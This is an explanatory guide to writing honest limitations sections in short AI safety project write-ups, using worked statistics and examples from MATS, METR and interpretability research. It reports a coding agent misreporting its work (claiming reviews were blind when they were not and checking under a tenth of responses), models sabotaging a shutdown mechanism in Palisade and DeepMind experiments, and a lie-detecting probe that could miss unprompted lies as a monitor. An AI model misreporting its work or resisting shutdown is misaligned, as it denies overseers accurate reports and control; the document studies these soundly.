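# Writing an honest limitations section in short AI safety project write-ups

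## What a limitations section is, and why research mentors ask for one

A limitations section is the part of a research report where the authors describe the weaknesses of their study. It can be three sentences or a page long, and it is sometimes part of another section, such as the discussion. Readers use it to judge how far they can rely on the findings. Newcomers to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, often write one for a short project write-up. This may be a blog post, application report or brief paper on a project of a few days to a few weeks, and it usually isn't peer reviewed.

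Some people produce a short write-up to apply for a research programme. MATS, which had 631 alumni by late 2026, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. One mentor, Neel Nanda, leads the Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. For the round that closed in August 2025, he asked applicants to work on a problem in that area for about 12 hours, and 20 at most, and send him a write-up of what they had learned. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. About 32 applicants would go on to a five-week online phase, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight of those would then do 12 weeks of research in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the next round with the same phases and number of places, but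 it doesn't give the length of the task, which may have changed.

An applicant can get a result in twelve hours but can rarely find out in that time whether it is right. They will not have tried every competing method or repeated the experiment on a second model. Nanda knew this when he set the task. He asked for evidence for and against a hypothesis and named scepticism and truth-seeking among the qualities he was looking for.

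### What counts as a limitation

A limitation is a drawback in the design or conduct of a study that may affect its findings or claims. Whether something is a drawback depends on the claim. For example, studying only one language model is a serious limitation if the author claims that language models in general hide their reasoning, but not if she claims that at least one does. Similarly, Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, warns against cherry-picked examples but says a single trustworthy example is enough to support a claim that something can happen.

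Authors also need to distinguish limitations from broader impacts, which are the effects of the work on society. Nanda and his co-authors found they could stop a model from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from its weights. Someone might use that finding to strip the safeguards from a public model. This is a broader impact, and it would be just as worrying if the experiments were flawless. A limitation would be a reason to doubt the finding itself, for instance if they had tested only one model.

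Future work is what the authors or others might do next. It overlaps with limitations, because an untested case is both a gap and an opportunity, but the wording matters. From "Future work could explore larger models", the reader can't tell whether the author has any reason to expect a different result there. "We tested only small models, and the effect shrank as they grew" gives that reason.

Many limitations in AI research concern baselines. A baseline is a simpler or standard method that a new method has to beat before its result means much. Nanda complains that researchers often show that a technique gets "decent" results and stop there. This supports only the weak claim that the technique works at all, but readers want to know whether it is worth using. For example, researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its internal activations.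 Nanda advises newcomers that a steering vector should beat a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model in plain language. A weak baseline also misleads readers. People enjoy tuning their own method and tend to give the baseline one quick try, so Nanda wants them to put real effort into making the baseline strong.

A confound is something that varied together with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. Nanda warns newcomers with the example of RMU, a method for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Its inventors attributed the results to a meaningful steering vector. Follow-up work found that the vector was so large that adding it simply broke the model, and that a random vector performed just as well. The inventors had changed both the direction and the size of the vector, and credited the direction when the size explained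 the result. Testing a random vector as a baseline takes very little work and would have exposed the confound.

### Four kinds of validity

A confound is one threat to validity, which is a specific way a conclusion could be wrong even though the author reported the data correctly. The psychologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell sorted these threats into four kinds in 1979, and researchers in many fields still use their list. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) contains good examples of three of them. It is an account by a fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for all their coding. The examples are mistakes the agent made, which people in a hurry also make.

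*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the pattern the author sees in them. The agent would get two successes out of four on an evaluation and dismiss the two failures as noise. With four trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of success rates compatible with the data) runs from about 7 to 93 per cent, so the result is compatible with a method that nearly always fails. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) draws on his experience supervising language model experiments to give a rule of thumb that about 300 test examples is the minimum for a clean signal and 1,000 is fairly safe. With 300 examples, a 50 per cent success rate has an interval of roughly 44 to 56 per cent.

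*Internal validity* concerns whether the factor under study caused the result within the experiment. The MATS fellow wanted a second copy of the model to review two datasets blind and guess the behaviour that only one of them showed. Claude Code often put the answer in the file name, for example by asking which behaviour was present in a file called "examples-of-sycophancy" (sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). The second copy could then guess correctly from the file name alone, so a correct guess was no evidence about the data.

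*Construct validity* means that a measurement captures what the author claims to measure. The same agent checked whether a dataset displayed a trait by searching for words associated with it, without reading the responses. The fellow then read some of them and found text that talked about the trait instead of displaying it. An author who called a count of such words a measure of sycophancy would be wrong, even if the count were accurate.

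*External validity* is the extent to which a finding holds for other models, prompts and settings. For example, Nanda and his colleagues reverse-engineered the whole algorithm that a tiny transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) had learned for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Nanda describes the result as a general claim about one specific model. He no longer recommends that newcomers study such toy models, because he doubts that specific insights from such artificial models will carry over to real ones.

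Collecting more data helps with the first of these problems but does very little for the other three, so an author who mentions only a small sample may have left out the most important limitation.

### The case for disclosure

Nanda argues that readers need to be told about a project's weaknesses if their confidence in the finding is to match the evidence for it. The author has worked with the data throughout the project and knows which run looked odd and which check was never done. A reader sees only the write-up and may miss a weakness that the author could have named in a sentence.

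He also says that when he reads a bold claim, he presumes it is false and looks for a flaw. If he finds one that the authors have not checked, he generally moves on. If they anticipated the objection and ran an experiment that answers it, the paper can become very exciting to him. An honest "we did not test this" is second best to running the experiment, though it may be all the author can offer in a 12-hour project.

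Nanda tells newcomers that a result being exciting is a reason to doubt it, because most true results are dull and a fair share of false ones are exciting. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 results are true, and that 3 of the true results and 21 of the false ones are exciting. Then 3 of the 24 exciting results are true, or about 13 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all results.

Being honest about limitations also helps a researcher's reputation. Nanda thinks that competent researchers see through hype, and that their opinions are the ones a newcomer should care about. He thinks much better of work that admits its limits up front, and he thinks less of people who pretend that their results are better than they are. He would also rather see a negative or inconclusive result with a careful analysis than a positive one with poor support, which is useful to know for someone with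 two days left and a method that does not quite work.

Nanda writes of being candid about limitations, "I'm not sure if this makes it easier or harder to get published." Elsewhere he says that one drawback of a PhD is that the pressure to publish can discourage students from admitting limitations. As a compromise, he advises his mentees to do the best science they can for most of the project, package it for the conference near the end, and undo any changes that made the work worse before posting it publicly. He concedes that most of his readers have more need to publish than he does.

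Nanda is describing his own reaction as an influential reader, and he believes other good researchers react the same way. Anyone applying to work with him can treat his argument as close to decisive. It is weaker evidence for a student whose next step depends on anonymous conference reviewers, who needs to look at studies of what reviewers and readers do.

Much of the content of a limitations section comes from experiments that authors realize are missing as they write. Perez gives no advice on limitations sections in his tips, but he says these discoveries are partly why a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more to write, since the authors then have to run the experiments. An applicant with two hours to write an executive summary will make the same discovery but have no time to run anything, so readers will learn about the missing experiment only if the limitations section mentions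 it. Perez also asks the people he supervises to report their doubts along with their progress, and to describe their experiments in full, because one or two missing details can often make a result impossible to interpret.

Other mentors build the concern into the research itself. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy's group tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, and its projects can include comparing new techniques with baselines. A newcomer there would presumably be expected to include that comparison.

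The MATS fellow's experience raises a difficulty for Nanda's first argument, which assumes that the author knows the work better than any reader does. Claude Code frequently reported that a review was blind when it was not, and when asked to check a long list of responses, it would often look at fewer than a tenth of them. An author who copies such a report into a write-up does not know what went untested, and so cannot disclose it. Nanda encouraged applicants to use language models and held them responsible for the quality of the code and the writing. He also recommends that researchers who let an AI write most of the code for a key experiment reimplement it by hand before they write up the results. That may be too much to ask in a 12-hour project, but the author can at least say which results a person checked.

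### Why it matters more for early safety results

Short projects can have wide influence. In one MATS cohort, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had done only the exploration phase turn their two-week sprints into papers. The work on removing refusals also came out of MATS, and it prompted projects at several leading AI companies, including one at Meta on fixing the weakness. Some material circulates before it is published. The MATS fellow recalls people at the programme offering to ask friends for datasets that were not yet public. Other researchers may therefore build on a finding, or cite it in a decision, before anyone has repeated the experiment.

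Early findings are also fragile. Nanda cites a 2021 analysis by Gordon and colleagues of 103 attempts to replicate psychology studies. Of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower, 74 per cent replicated, compared with only 28 per cent of those with a p-value between 0.005 and 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. The exact rates may not carry over to machine learning, but a few days of work tend to produce small samples, which make it hard to reach the stricter threshold unless the effect is large.

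Errors in safety claims can also stay hidden. If someone wrongly reports that a training trick raises test scores, the next person to try it will see that the scores don't improve. But suppose a short post reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can detect when the model is lying. The author tested it only on cases where the prompt told the model to lie. A company reads the post and installs the probe as a monitor. If the probe misses lies that the model comes up with unprompted, the monitor raises no alert, just as it would if the model were honest. If the author had included one sentence about the kind of lies tested, the company would have known what to check first.

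## Finding what the project did not test

The researcher could write that sentence only after noticing that every lie she tested came from an instruction in the prompt. Gaps like this are hard to see in your own project, so it helps to look for them in a fixed order. The researcher writes down exactly what she claims, lists where gaps could have arisen, checks the evidence, and then decides what to do about each gap.

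In this invented example, a newcomer spends two weeks trying to make one language model flatter its users less. The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), which is small by current standards. She computes a steering vector meant to reduce flattery. She then collects prompts in which users ask for feedback on their own writing, and draws two separate random sets of 20 from them. The model answers the first set normally and the second with the vector added. Another language model, the judge, labels 14 of the 20 normal answers and 9 of the 20 steered answers as flattering. She reads the steered answers and finds none that are garbled or off topic. Her draft title is "Steering removes flattery from language models".

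### Write each claim as one sentence

In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda sorts claims by strength:

- An *existence proof* is a claim that something happens at least once. "With this vector, the model gave candid feedback on a poem that it otherwise flatters."
- A *systematic* claim is that something generally happens. "This vector reduces flattery across many kinds of request."
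- A *hedged* claim includes the strength of the evidence. "There is tentative evidence that this vector reduces flattery."
- A *narrow* claim holds only under stated conditions. "This vector reduces flattery in this model when users ask about their own writing."

He also lists guarantees, claims that something is always true, which nobody can support with 40 answers from a language model.

The draft title is a systematic claim about all language models. Her data don't even support the existence proof above, because the model never answered the same prompt both with and without the vector. She can defend a narrow, hedged claim: "We have tentative evidence that, in one 8-billion-parameter model, this vector lowers the share of feedback answers that one model judge labels flattering."

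Her draft also implies two claims that she hasn't written down. Calling her discovery a "flattery direction" implies that the vector's direction produces the effect, and recommending it implies that it doesn't otherwise change the answers. She should write these out too, because each needs its own evidence.

### List where gaps could have arisen

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for finding limitations, developed with 30 researchers. A researcher using it first spends about 15 minutes on the sources of limitations, which are constraints she could not avoid, such as time or computing power; things that went wrong, such as failed experiments; and decisions, such as which dataset to use. She then spends about half an hour listing the limitations and classifying them by type. The seven types include fidelity (how well the study matches the real problem), generalizability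 (whether the results hold elsewhere) and robustness (whether small changes would alter them). For each limitation, she spends another ten minutes on what she could have done instead and what readers need to know. Drafting the section takes about 25 more minutes.

The designers disagreed about whether to begin with sources or types, so they tried both orders with different participants. People who saw the types first stuck too closely to the listed examples. Those who began with sources thought back over why they had made each decision and came up with more varied ideas. This is the designers' impression from interviews, and they did not measure the difference, but it makes sense. Almost anyone can see the word "generalizability" and write "we tested only one model", but an author has to go back through the project to remember that the first version failed.

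The newcomer's worksheet might begin like this:

| Limitation | Type | Source | Alternative | What readers should know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Generalizability | Constraint: two weeks | Repeat on a model from another developer | The method may fail elsewhere |
| An earlier vector, added at a later layer, garbled the answers | Robustness | Something went wrong | Test several layers systematically | The result depends on the layer |
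| Nobody checked the judge's labels | Fidelity | Decision | Label the answers by hand | "Flattering" means whatever the judge counts as flattering |

Missing baselines and confounds don't fit naturally into any of the seven types. An early prototype had a "validity/rigor" type, but the final version does not. Short safety projects often have these two problems, so the author has to check for them separately.

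### Baselines and confounds

The newcomer has left out two baselines. The first is a system prompt telling the model to give candid feedback. If that works as well as her vector, few people have a reason to use the vector. The second is a random vector of equal size. If that works as well as hers, the direction she found has nothing to do with flattery.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the first version of RMU, the unlearning method in Nanda's warning to newcomers, without this second comparison. The paper called the method CUT and presented it alongside a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The researchers gave a model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" some topic, such as penetration testing, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. They then trained the model to shift its activations in the resulting direction whenever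 it read hazardous text. They wrote that this was more precise than steering towards a generic direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent (guessing would give 25), while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.5 points.

The researchers did compare CUT with three baselines, and it beat all of them. They later found the confound themselves and reported it in an update to the paper, where they replaced CUT with RMU, a simpler method that uses random vectors. Nanda's short account leaves out this correction. Their explanation was wrong, but their claim that CUT lowers accuracy held up.

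The newcomer's experiment also has a confound. Her steered answers are noticeably shorter than the normal ones, and a short answer has less room for praise, so she may have found a direction for brevity. To check, she could ask the unsteered model to keep its answers short and see whether the judge's count of flattering answers falls by as much.

Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. One possible explanation is self-preservation. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda similarly tested a simpler explanation, that the model had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority.

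In their version, the model works through maths problems and learns partway that its next request will shut the machine down before it can submit its answers. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to allow a shutdown, and it made the request straight away in 84 per cent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. Compliance rose to 100 per cent when they added that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, and stayed there when they told the model it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each version. As a further control, they moved the shutdown to after the task, and all three models complied every time.

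Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that this setup has too many confounds to provide good evidence of self-preservation, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. Their own test had a confound too. The new prompt also told the model to keep making requests, because the model sometimes took a shutdown to mean that it should do nothing. This added instruction may account for part of the rise from 84 per cent.

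Palisade replied that it had never claimed a survival drive, and it agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But it had found that the same instruction did not end the resistance in every model. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a model might resist a shutdown because it understands that the shutdown would stop it from finishing, but give explicit orders higher priority. Such a model would also comply 100 per cent of the time once the order was clear. Nanda answered that such reasoning about one task is no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because both sides would have predicted the same result.

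A prediction made in advance can come true even when the explanation behind it is wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, argues that a small network trained to combine permutations (reorderings) of five items represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Nanda had worked out this algorithm before the key evidence came in, and he felt very confident when the evidence fitted. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". They found neurons that sort permutations into sets, such as all those with item 5 in first place, and argued that the network identifies the answer from the sets that contain it.

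Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors that the network has learned. They also applied a tougher test by turning an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. Their own explanation let them guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe the first two explanations as partially correct.

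Nobody expects a newcomer to settle a question like that in two weeks, but she can check which other explanations would have predicted her results. The fall from 14 to 9 could have happened because the vector reduced flattery, or because it merely shortened the answers.

### Sample size

It is also what she might see if the vector did nothing. The flattery rate fell from 70 to 45 per cent, a drop of 25 points. For two separate samples, the usual approximation for the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of the difference is

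√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 30 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to 55 points. The data are compatible with a vector that removes most of the flattery and with one that slightly increases it.

She can rearrange the formula to find how many prompts she needs. For a margin of 10 points at the same two rates, the number per condition is 1.96² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.10², or about 176. If the drop were still 25 points, the interval would run from 15 to 35 points.

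Counts of zero need a different calculation. She saw no damaged answers in 20, but if the vector damaged 14 per cent of answers, she would still get a clean set about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Her result is therefore consistent with a damage rate of up to about 14 per cent. *Alignment drift*, a researcher's notes for people new to such experiments, gives a rule of thumb that if X examples are all good, the share of bad ones is probably at most 1/X. For 20 answers that would be 5 per cent, which is too optimistic. A vector that damaged 5 per cent of answers would produce a clean set more than a third of the time, so 3/X is a safer limit.

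Standard software can make a result of zero look more certain than it is. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated the shutdown experiment on o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. The participant reported a standard error of 0.0 for the second result and concluded that the new prompts fully eliminate the resistance. But the usual formula gives a standard error of zero whenever all the outcomes are the same, and the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

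### Measurement, generality and choice of examples

The judge may be measuring the wrong thing, for instance by labelling any curt answer as candid. The newcomer can label the 40 answers herself, without knowing which are steered, and count how often she agrees with the judge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly used a model to classify Gemini's reasoning and checked a sample of its labels by hand.

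She also needs to look at how she defined damage, because an answer can be fluent and still misjudge the poem. *Alignment drift* suggests tracking a model's score on a standard knowledge test, and warns that a steady score is necessary but not enough to show the model is undamaged.

All her prompts ask for feedback on writing. The vector might do nothing when a user wants praise for a business plan or agreement with a false belief. Lan and colleagues list this as a known weakness of steering, which can work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop it. They recommend testing on diverse benchmarks.

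Her draft shows three gushing normal answers and three candid steered ones, which she chose because the contrast was clear. She could pick six at random instead, or print all 40 in an appendix. She should also report how many vectors and layers she tried before she found one that worked. Palisade wrote about its own experiment that there are so many possible prompts and environments that a patient researcher can find almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the researcher looked. Palisade had found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt, but readers couldn't have known that.

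### Test, narrow or disclose

For each gap, the author can run the missing test, narrow the claim until the gap no longer affects it, or disclose the gap. The choice depends on whether a plausible result of the test would change her claim and whether she has time to run it.

If the newcomer finds these gaps with three days to go, she should rerun the experiment with about 176 prompts per condition and add the random vector and the system prompt. Any of the three could overturn one of her claims or make the method pointless. They also take little work, because she already has the code and the judge does the labelling. If an author only discloses that she skipped a test that takes an afternoon, readers may wonder why she didn't run it.

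Testing a second model, though, could take most of another week, because she would have to compute a new vector and search for the right layer again. She doesn't need to claim anything about other models, so she can narrow the claim to the one she tested.

Narrowing the claim can also partly address a confound. If she has no time to check whether shorter answers explain the drop, she can stop calling her vector a flattery direction and claim only that the judge labelled fewer answers flattering. Narrowing doesn't help with a small sample, because the confidence interval is just as wide whether the claim covers one model or all of them. An author can also narrow a claim until it is true but useless, as in "The judge labelled 9 of these 20 answers flattering."

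She should disclose the gaps that matter and that she can neither test nor remove by narrowing her claims. Smith and colleagues advise authors who are short of space to choose the limitations that most affect the validity of the findings. By that standard, the interval that includes zero is much more important to disclose than the choice of layer.

In this example the newcomer finds the gaps an hour before her deadline, after her access to a GPU (the processor that runs the model) has ended, so she can't run anything more. She narrows the title to one model and one kind of request, drops the claim about direction and replaces her six examples with a random selection. She will still have to explain the sample of 20, the two untried baselines, the shorter answers and the unchecked judge to the reader.

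## Wording the limitations and the epistemic status note

With an hour left, she should begin with the gap that could most damage her claim. To find it, she can imagine the worst plausible result of each missing test and ask what would be left of her narrowed claim. If a larger sample showed no drop, the claim would be false. If shorter answers or a faulty judge explained the drop, the claim would still be true as worded, but the vector might not be reducing flattery, which is what readers care about. If either untried baseline worked as well, the drop would be real, but her vector would have no advantage over that baseline.

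So she should start with the sample, then cover the length of the answers and the judge, and finish with the two baselines. The order depends on the claim, and if she had written that steering beats prompting, the untried system prompt would come first.

### Four parts to each entry

Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019), in *Limited by our limitations*, complain that authors in medical education too often just list their limitations. They want authors to describe each one, explain what it implies for the findings, discuss alternative approaches and report any steps they took to reduce the problem. A project of a few days seldom has such steps to report, so a short write-up can give the test that would settle the question instead. The newcomer's entry on the system prompt might have these parts:

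- *What she did not do:* "I did not compare the vector with a system prompt asking for candid feedback."
- *Which claim this affects, and in which direction:* "If the prompt works as well, the drop I measured stands, but few people have a reason to use the vector."
- *Why she did not do it:* "I thought of it after my GPU access had ended."
- *What would settle it:* "Run the unsteered model with that prompt and have the same judge label the answers."

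The reason can be short, but anyone planning a follow-up needs to know whether she tried the comparison and failed or never tried it.

The direction of a bias takes more thought. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, ask authors to give the direction and size of any bias and explain their reasoning. Suppose the newcomer's judge misses 20 per cent of flattering answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of candid ones, equally often with and without the vector. If the true flattery rate is p, the measured rate is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. Every true difference then shrinks to 70 per cent of its size, so a measured drop of 25 points would mean a true drop of about 36. But if the judge misses more flattery in short answers, its mistakes can exaggerate the drop. If she wrote only "The judge may be inaccurate", readers couldn't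 tell which case was more likely. She knows from reading the steered answers that they are shorter, so she can warn readers that exaggeration is the bigger worry.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has published a good example of this kind of entry. Its first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. The 16 developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025 and warned near the top of its report (METR, 2026) that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR explained that this probably made its estimate of the speedup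 too low. It attributed the problem mainly to rising expectations of AI, and partly to its own decision to cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It also listed designs that might work better, such as shorter, more intensive experiments or giving everyone fixed tasks.

The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. A reader told only that there were "selection effects", and not their direction, might conclude that AI barely helps. METR's reasoning is weak in one respect, because it relies on developers being roughly right about where AI would help them most. In the first study they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, so the bias may be smaller than METR thinks. Readers can make this objection only because METR gave its reasons.

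### Confession, dismissal and reflection

*The art of limitations* (Lingard, 2015), a column on academic writing, describes three styles of limitations section, which also appear in a later chapter of the same name by Lingard and Watling (2021). In the post about a lie-detecting probe tested only on lies that the prompt asked for, the limitations section would read differently in each style.

In a *confession*, the author asks readers to forgive a flaw: "Due to limited time, we tested the probe only on instructed lies." The sentence is true, but readers have to work out the consequences themselves. Lingard thinks authors write this way because they expect credit for spotting a flaw before a reviewer does.

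In a *dismissal*, the author admits a flaw and then denies that it matters: "We tested only instructed lies, but we are confident that the probe detects deception in general." Lingard attributes this style to the fear that reviewers will use any admitted limitation as a reason to reject the paper.

In a *reflection*, the author explains what the flaw makes uncertain and what readers should do about it: "Every lie in our test set followed an instruction to lie. The probe may be detecting the instruction, in which case it would miss lies that a model comes up with by itself. Test it on such lies before using it as a monitor." Lingard recommends this style, though she concedes it takes more space and may give hostile reviewers more to attack. Blog posts don't go through peer review, but an applicant's write-up is read by someone choosing between candidates.

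An author who has evidence can still argue that a limitation is harmless, but the probe's author offers only her confidence. Becker and colleagues, by contrast, examined 21 features of their study that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence that five did and evidence against six, and for the other ten the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing. They concluded that the experimental design was unlikely to be the main cause but couldn't entirely rule it out.

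Ross and Bibler Zaidi also object to generic caveats, such as an unexplained "small sample size", and advise authors to leave out limitations that most studies share. Writers can spot a generic caveat by checking whether it would also fit someone else's write-up. "Our results may not generalise to other models" would fit almost any project that used one model, while "The vector worked at one layer and garbled the answers at a later one" is specific to her project.

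### A weak version and a good one

The newcomer's first attempt might look like this:

> This was a short project with limited compute, so I used a relatively small number of prompts and only one model, and my results may not generalise. Language model judges are imperfect, although mine performed well in my experience. I did not have time to compare the vector with every possible baseline. The steered answers also differed somewhat in style from the normal ones, but I do not believe this affects my conclusions. Still, the drop in flattery was large and in line with my hypothesis, and I am confident that steering is a promising approach. Future work could explore larger models, more diverse prompts and additional baselines.

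With the same facts, she could write:

> My sample is too small to show that the vector works. With 20 prompts per condition, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from −5 to 55 points. About 176 prompts per condition would reduce the margin of error to 10 points. The steered answers were also shorter. If the judge tends to label short answers as candid, I have overstated the drop, and there may be none. Asking the unsteered model for short answers would test this. I have not yet checked the judge's labels by hand. I also did not try a random vector of equal size or a system prompt asking for candid feedback. If either works as well, there is little reason to use my vector. I thought of these comparisons after my GPU access had ended.

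The two versions cover almost the same gaps, so someone using a checklist might pass both. But in the weak version, she never tells readers that the true effect could be zero. "Every possible baseline" hides that she tried neither of the obvious ones, and "differed somewhat in style" hides the possible explanation that the answers were shorter. She also says she used only one model, which the good version leaves out because her title already names it.

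Explaining why a limitation exists can also show an author that she still has time to fix it. For example, labelling 40 answers by hand doesn't need a GPU. If she can't do it before the deadline, she can do it the same evening and update the post.

### The epistemic status note

Readers of the good version know what might be wrong, but they still don't know what she believes overall. She can tell them in an epistemic status note, a line or short paragraph at the top of a post that states how confident the author is and why.

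The practice began on personal websites. *Epistemic State*, a page the blogger muflax last modified in 2011, explains marking each text as believed, partly believed or not believed. Muflax no longer agreed with some old texts but wanted to keep them online without seeming to endorse them. A commenter, quanticle, gave the later history on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many people also post AI safety research. The essayist Gwern turned the markers into a standard scale of probability words based on those intelligence analysts use. The blogger Scott Alexander then replaced the scale with free text, and other people copied him.

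In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, set out a more demanding practice he calls reasoning transparency. It aims to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He recommends opening with a summary that links to the details, indicating which considerations matter most, and saying how confident you are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim or a hunch. In one report he said he had spent less than an hour on a review, so he had looked only for systematic reviews from one trusted organisation. In another he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim.

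Muehlhauser suggests giving probabilities for the claims that matter most, because readers interpret words such as "plausible" differently. The newcomer might write:

> Epistemic status: exploratory. I spent two weeks on this, and nobody else has checked the code. This is the second vector I tried; the first garbled the answers. I am about 80 per cent confident that the second vector lowers the judge's flattery count in this model, but only about 40 per cent confident that it would still do so if the answers stayed the same length. I would not rely on it yet.

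The 80 per cent is compatible with a confidence interval that includes zero, because most of that interval lies on the side of a real drop. The 40 per cent is her own judgement, which readers couldn't have worked out from the list of gaps. The note doesn't explain how to test the vector properly, so she needs the limitations section as well.

Some LessWrong users think these notes do more harm than good. The discussion followed a proposal by Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* to let authors label their posts "exploratory", "my best guess" or "authoritative". Quanticle wrote that most authors used free-text notes to show off their wit, and supported the idea only if authors had to choose from a fixed list. When another user argued that even the note "Casual" suggests the author did little research, Said Achmiz replied that only insiders can be relied on to read it that way.

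More seriously, authors can use a note to excuse careless claims. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, the author admits to having started using them as "a hack in order to publish half-baked ideas". Readers might even trust such claims more if they take the note as a sign of a careful author.

Raemon replied that an epistemic status note lets writers state their confidence separately from their prose. The blogger Sarah Constantin had written a post that sounded more confident than she was, and when people complained, she explained that trying to sound modest enough made it harder for her to think. Another commenter added that with a note, readers don't have to read a qualifier in every sentence, and people are encouraged to share tentative ideas. Gordon Seidoh Worley disagreed, saying that he finds out what he thinks by looking for words that match his confidence.

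Raemon's defence works better for an essay, which people tend to read as a whole, than for an experiment. Other researchers will quote the newcomer's result without her note, so the sentence that states it has to be accurate on its own. She can check this by covering the note and looking for claims that now sound too strong.

### Where to put the caveats

Nanda warns in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that readers rarely take away more than a few sentences. METR saw this happen with an earlier paper on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The paper discussed at length that its results covered only software tasks that a program can score, but many people applied them to all tasks. METR (2025) wished it had made this limitation clearer in places such as the blog post.

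For the developer study, METR expected many people to see only the main graph, so it put as much context as it could into the graph's title and subtitle. It started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added details such as the developers' experience and the size of their projects. It also considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup", which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere. METR rejected that title because the slowdown was a real result that deserved clear reporting, especially as it was hard to reconcile with METR's own earlier work. An author choosing a cautious title can also be tempted to replace an awkward result with a safer one.

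In the paper's introduction, Becker and colleagues also list what their results do not imply. The results don't show that AI is useless in other realistic settings, and they don't rule out that future models or better use of existing tools might speed up the same developers. By early 2026, METR thought developers probably were faster with AI. Such a list is worth the space when an author can predict how people will misread her. The newcomer could add, "This does not show that steering works better than prompting."

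In a general warning on its informal interpretability posts, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The June update in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses the same wording as *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The warning serves as a shared epistemic status note and lets researchers publish small findings that might never become papers. But it applies equally to every result, so readers can't use it to tell a solid one from a shaky one. In the May 2026 update, it appears above a post titled "Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior", and anyone who repeats that title will probably omit the warning.

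A caveat left out of the summary does little for people who read only the summary. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe having AI agents develop training methods to reduce problems such as deception. According to their summary, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods, which "underperform the best AAR methods" (AAR stands for automated alignment researcher). Where they report the result, Chen and colleagues explain that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. They add that the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Neither caveat appears in the summary, the limitations section or the conclusion.

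They handle side effects in a similar way. In the summary, the methods "largely" preserve the models' general capabilities, and the conclusion omits "largely". Only an appendix reports that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the check could miss a loss of about 11 points, and falls on all ten problems look more like a real loss than chance. The summary had room for "with some loss of instruction-following".

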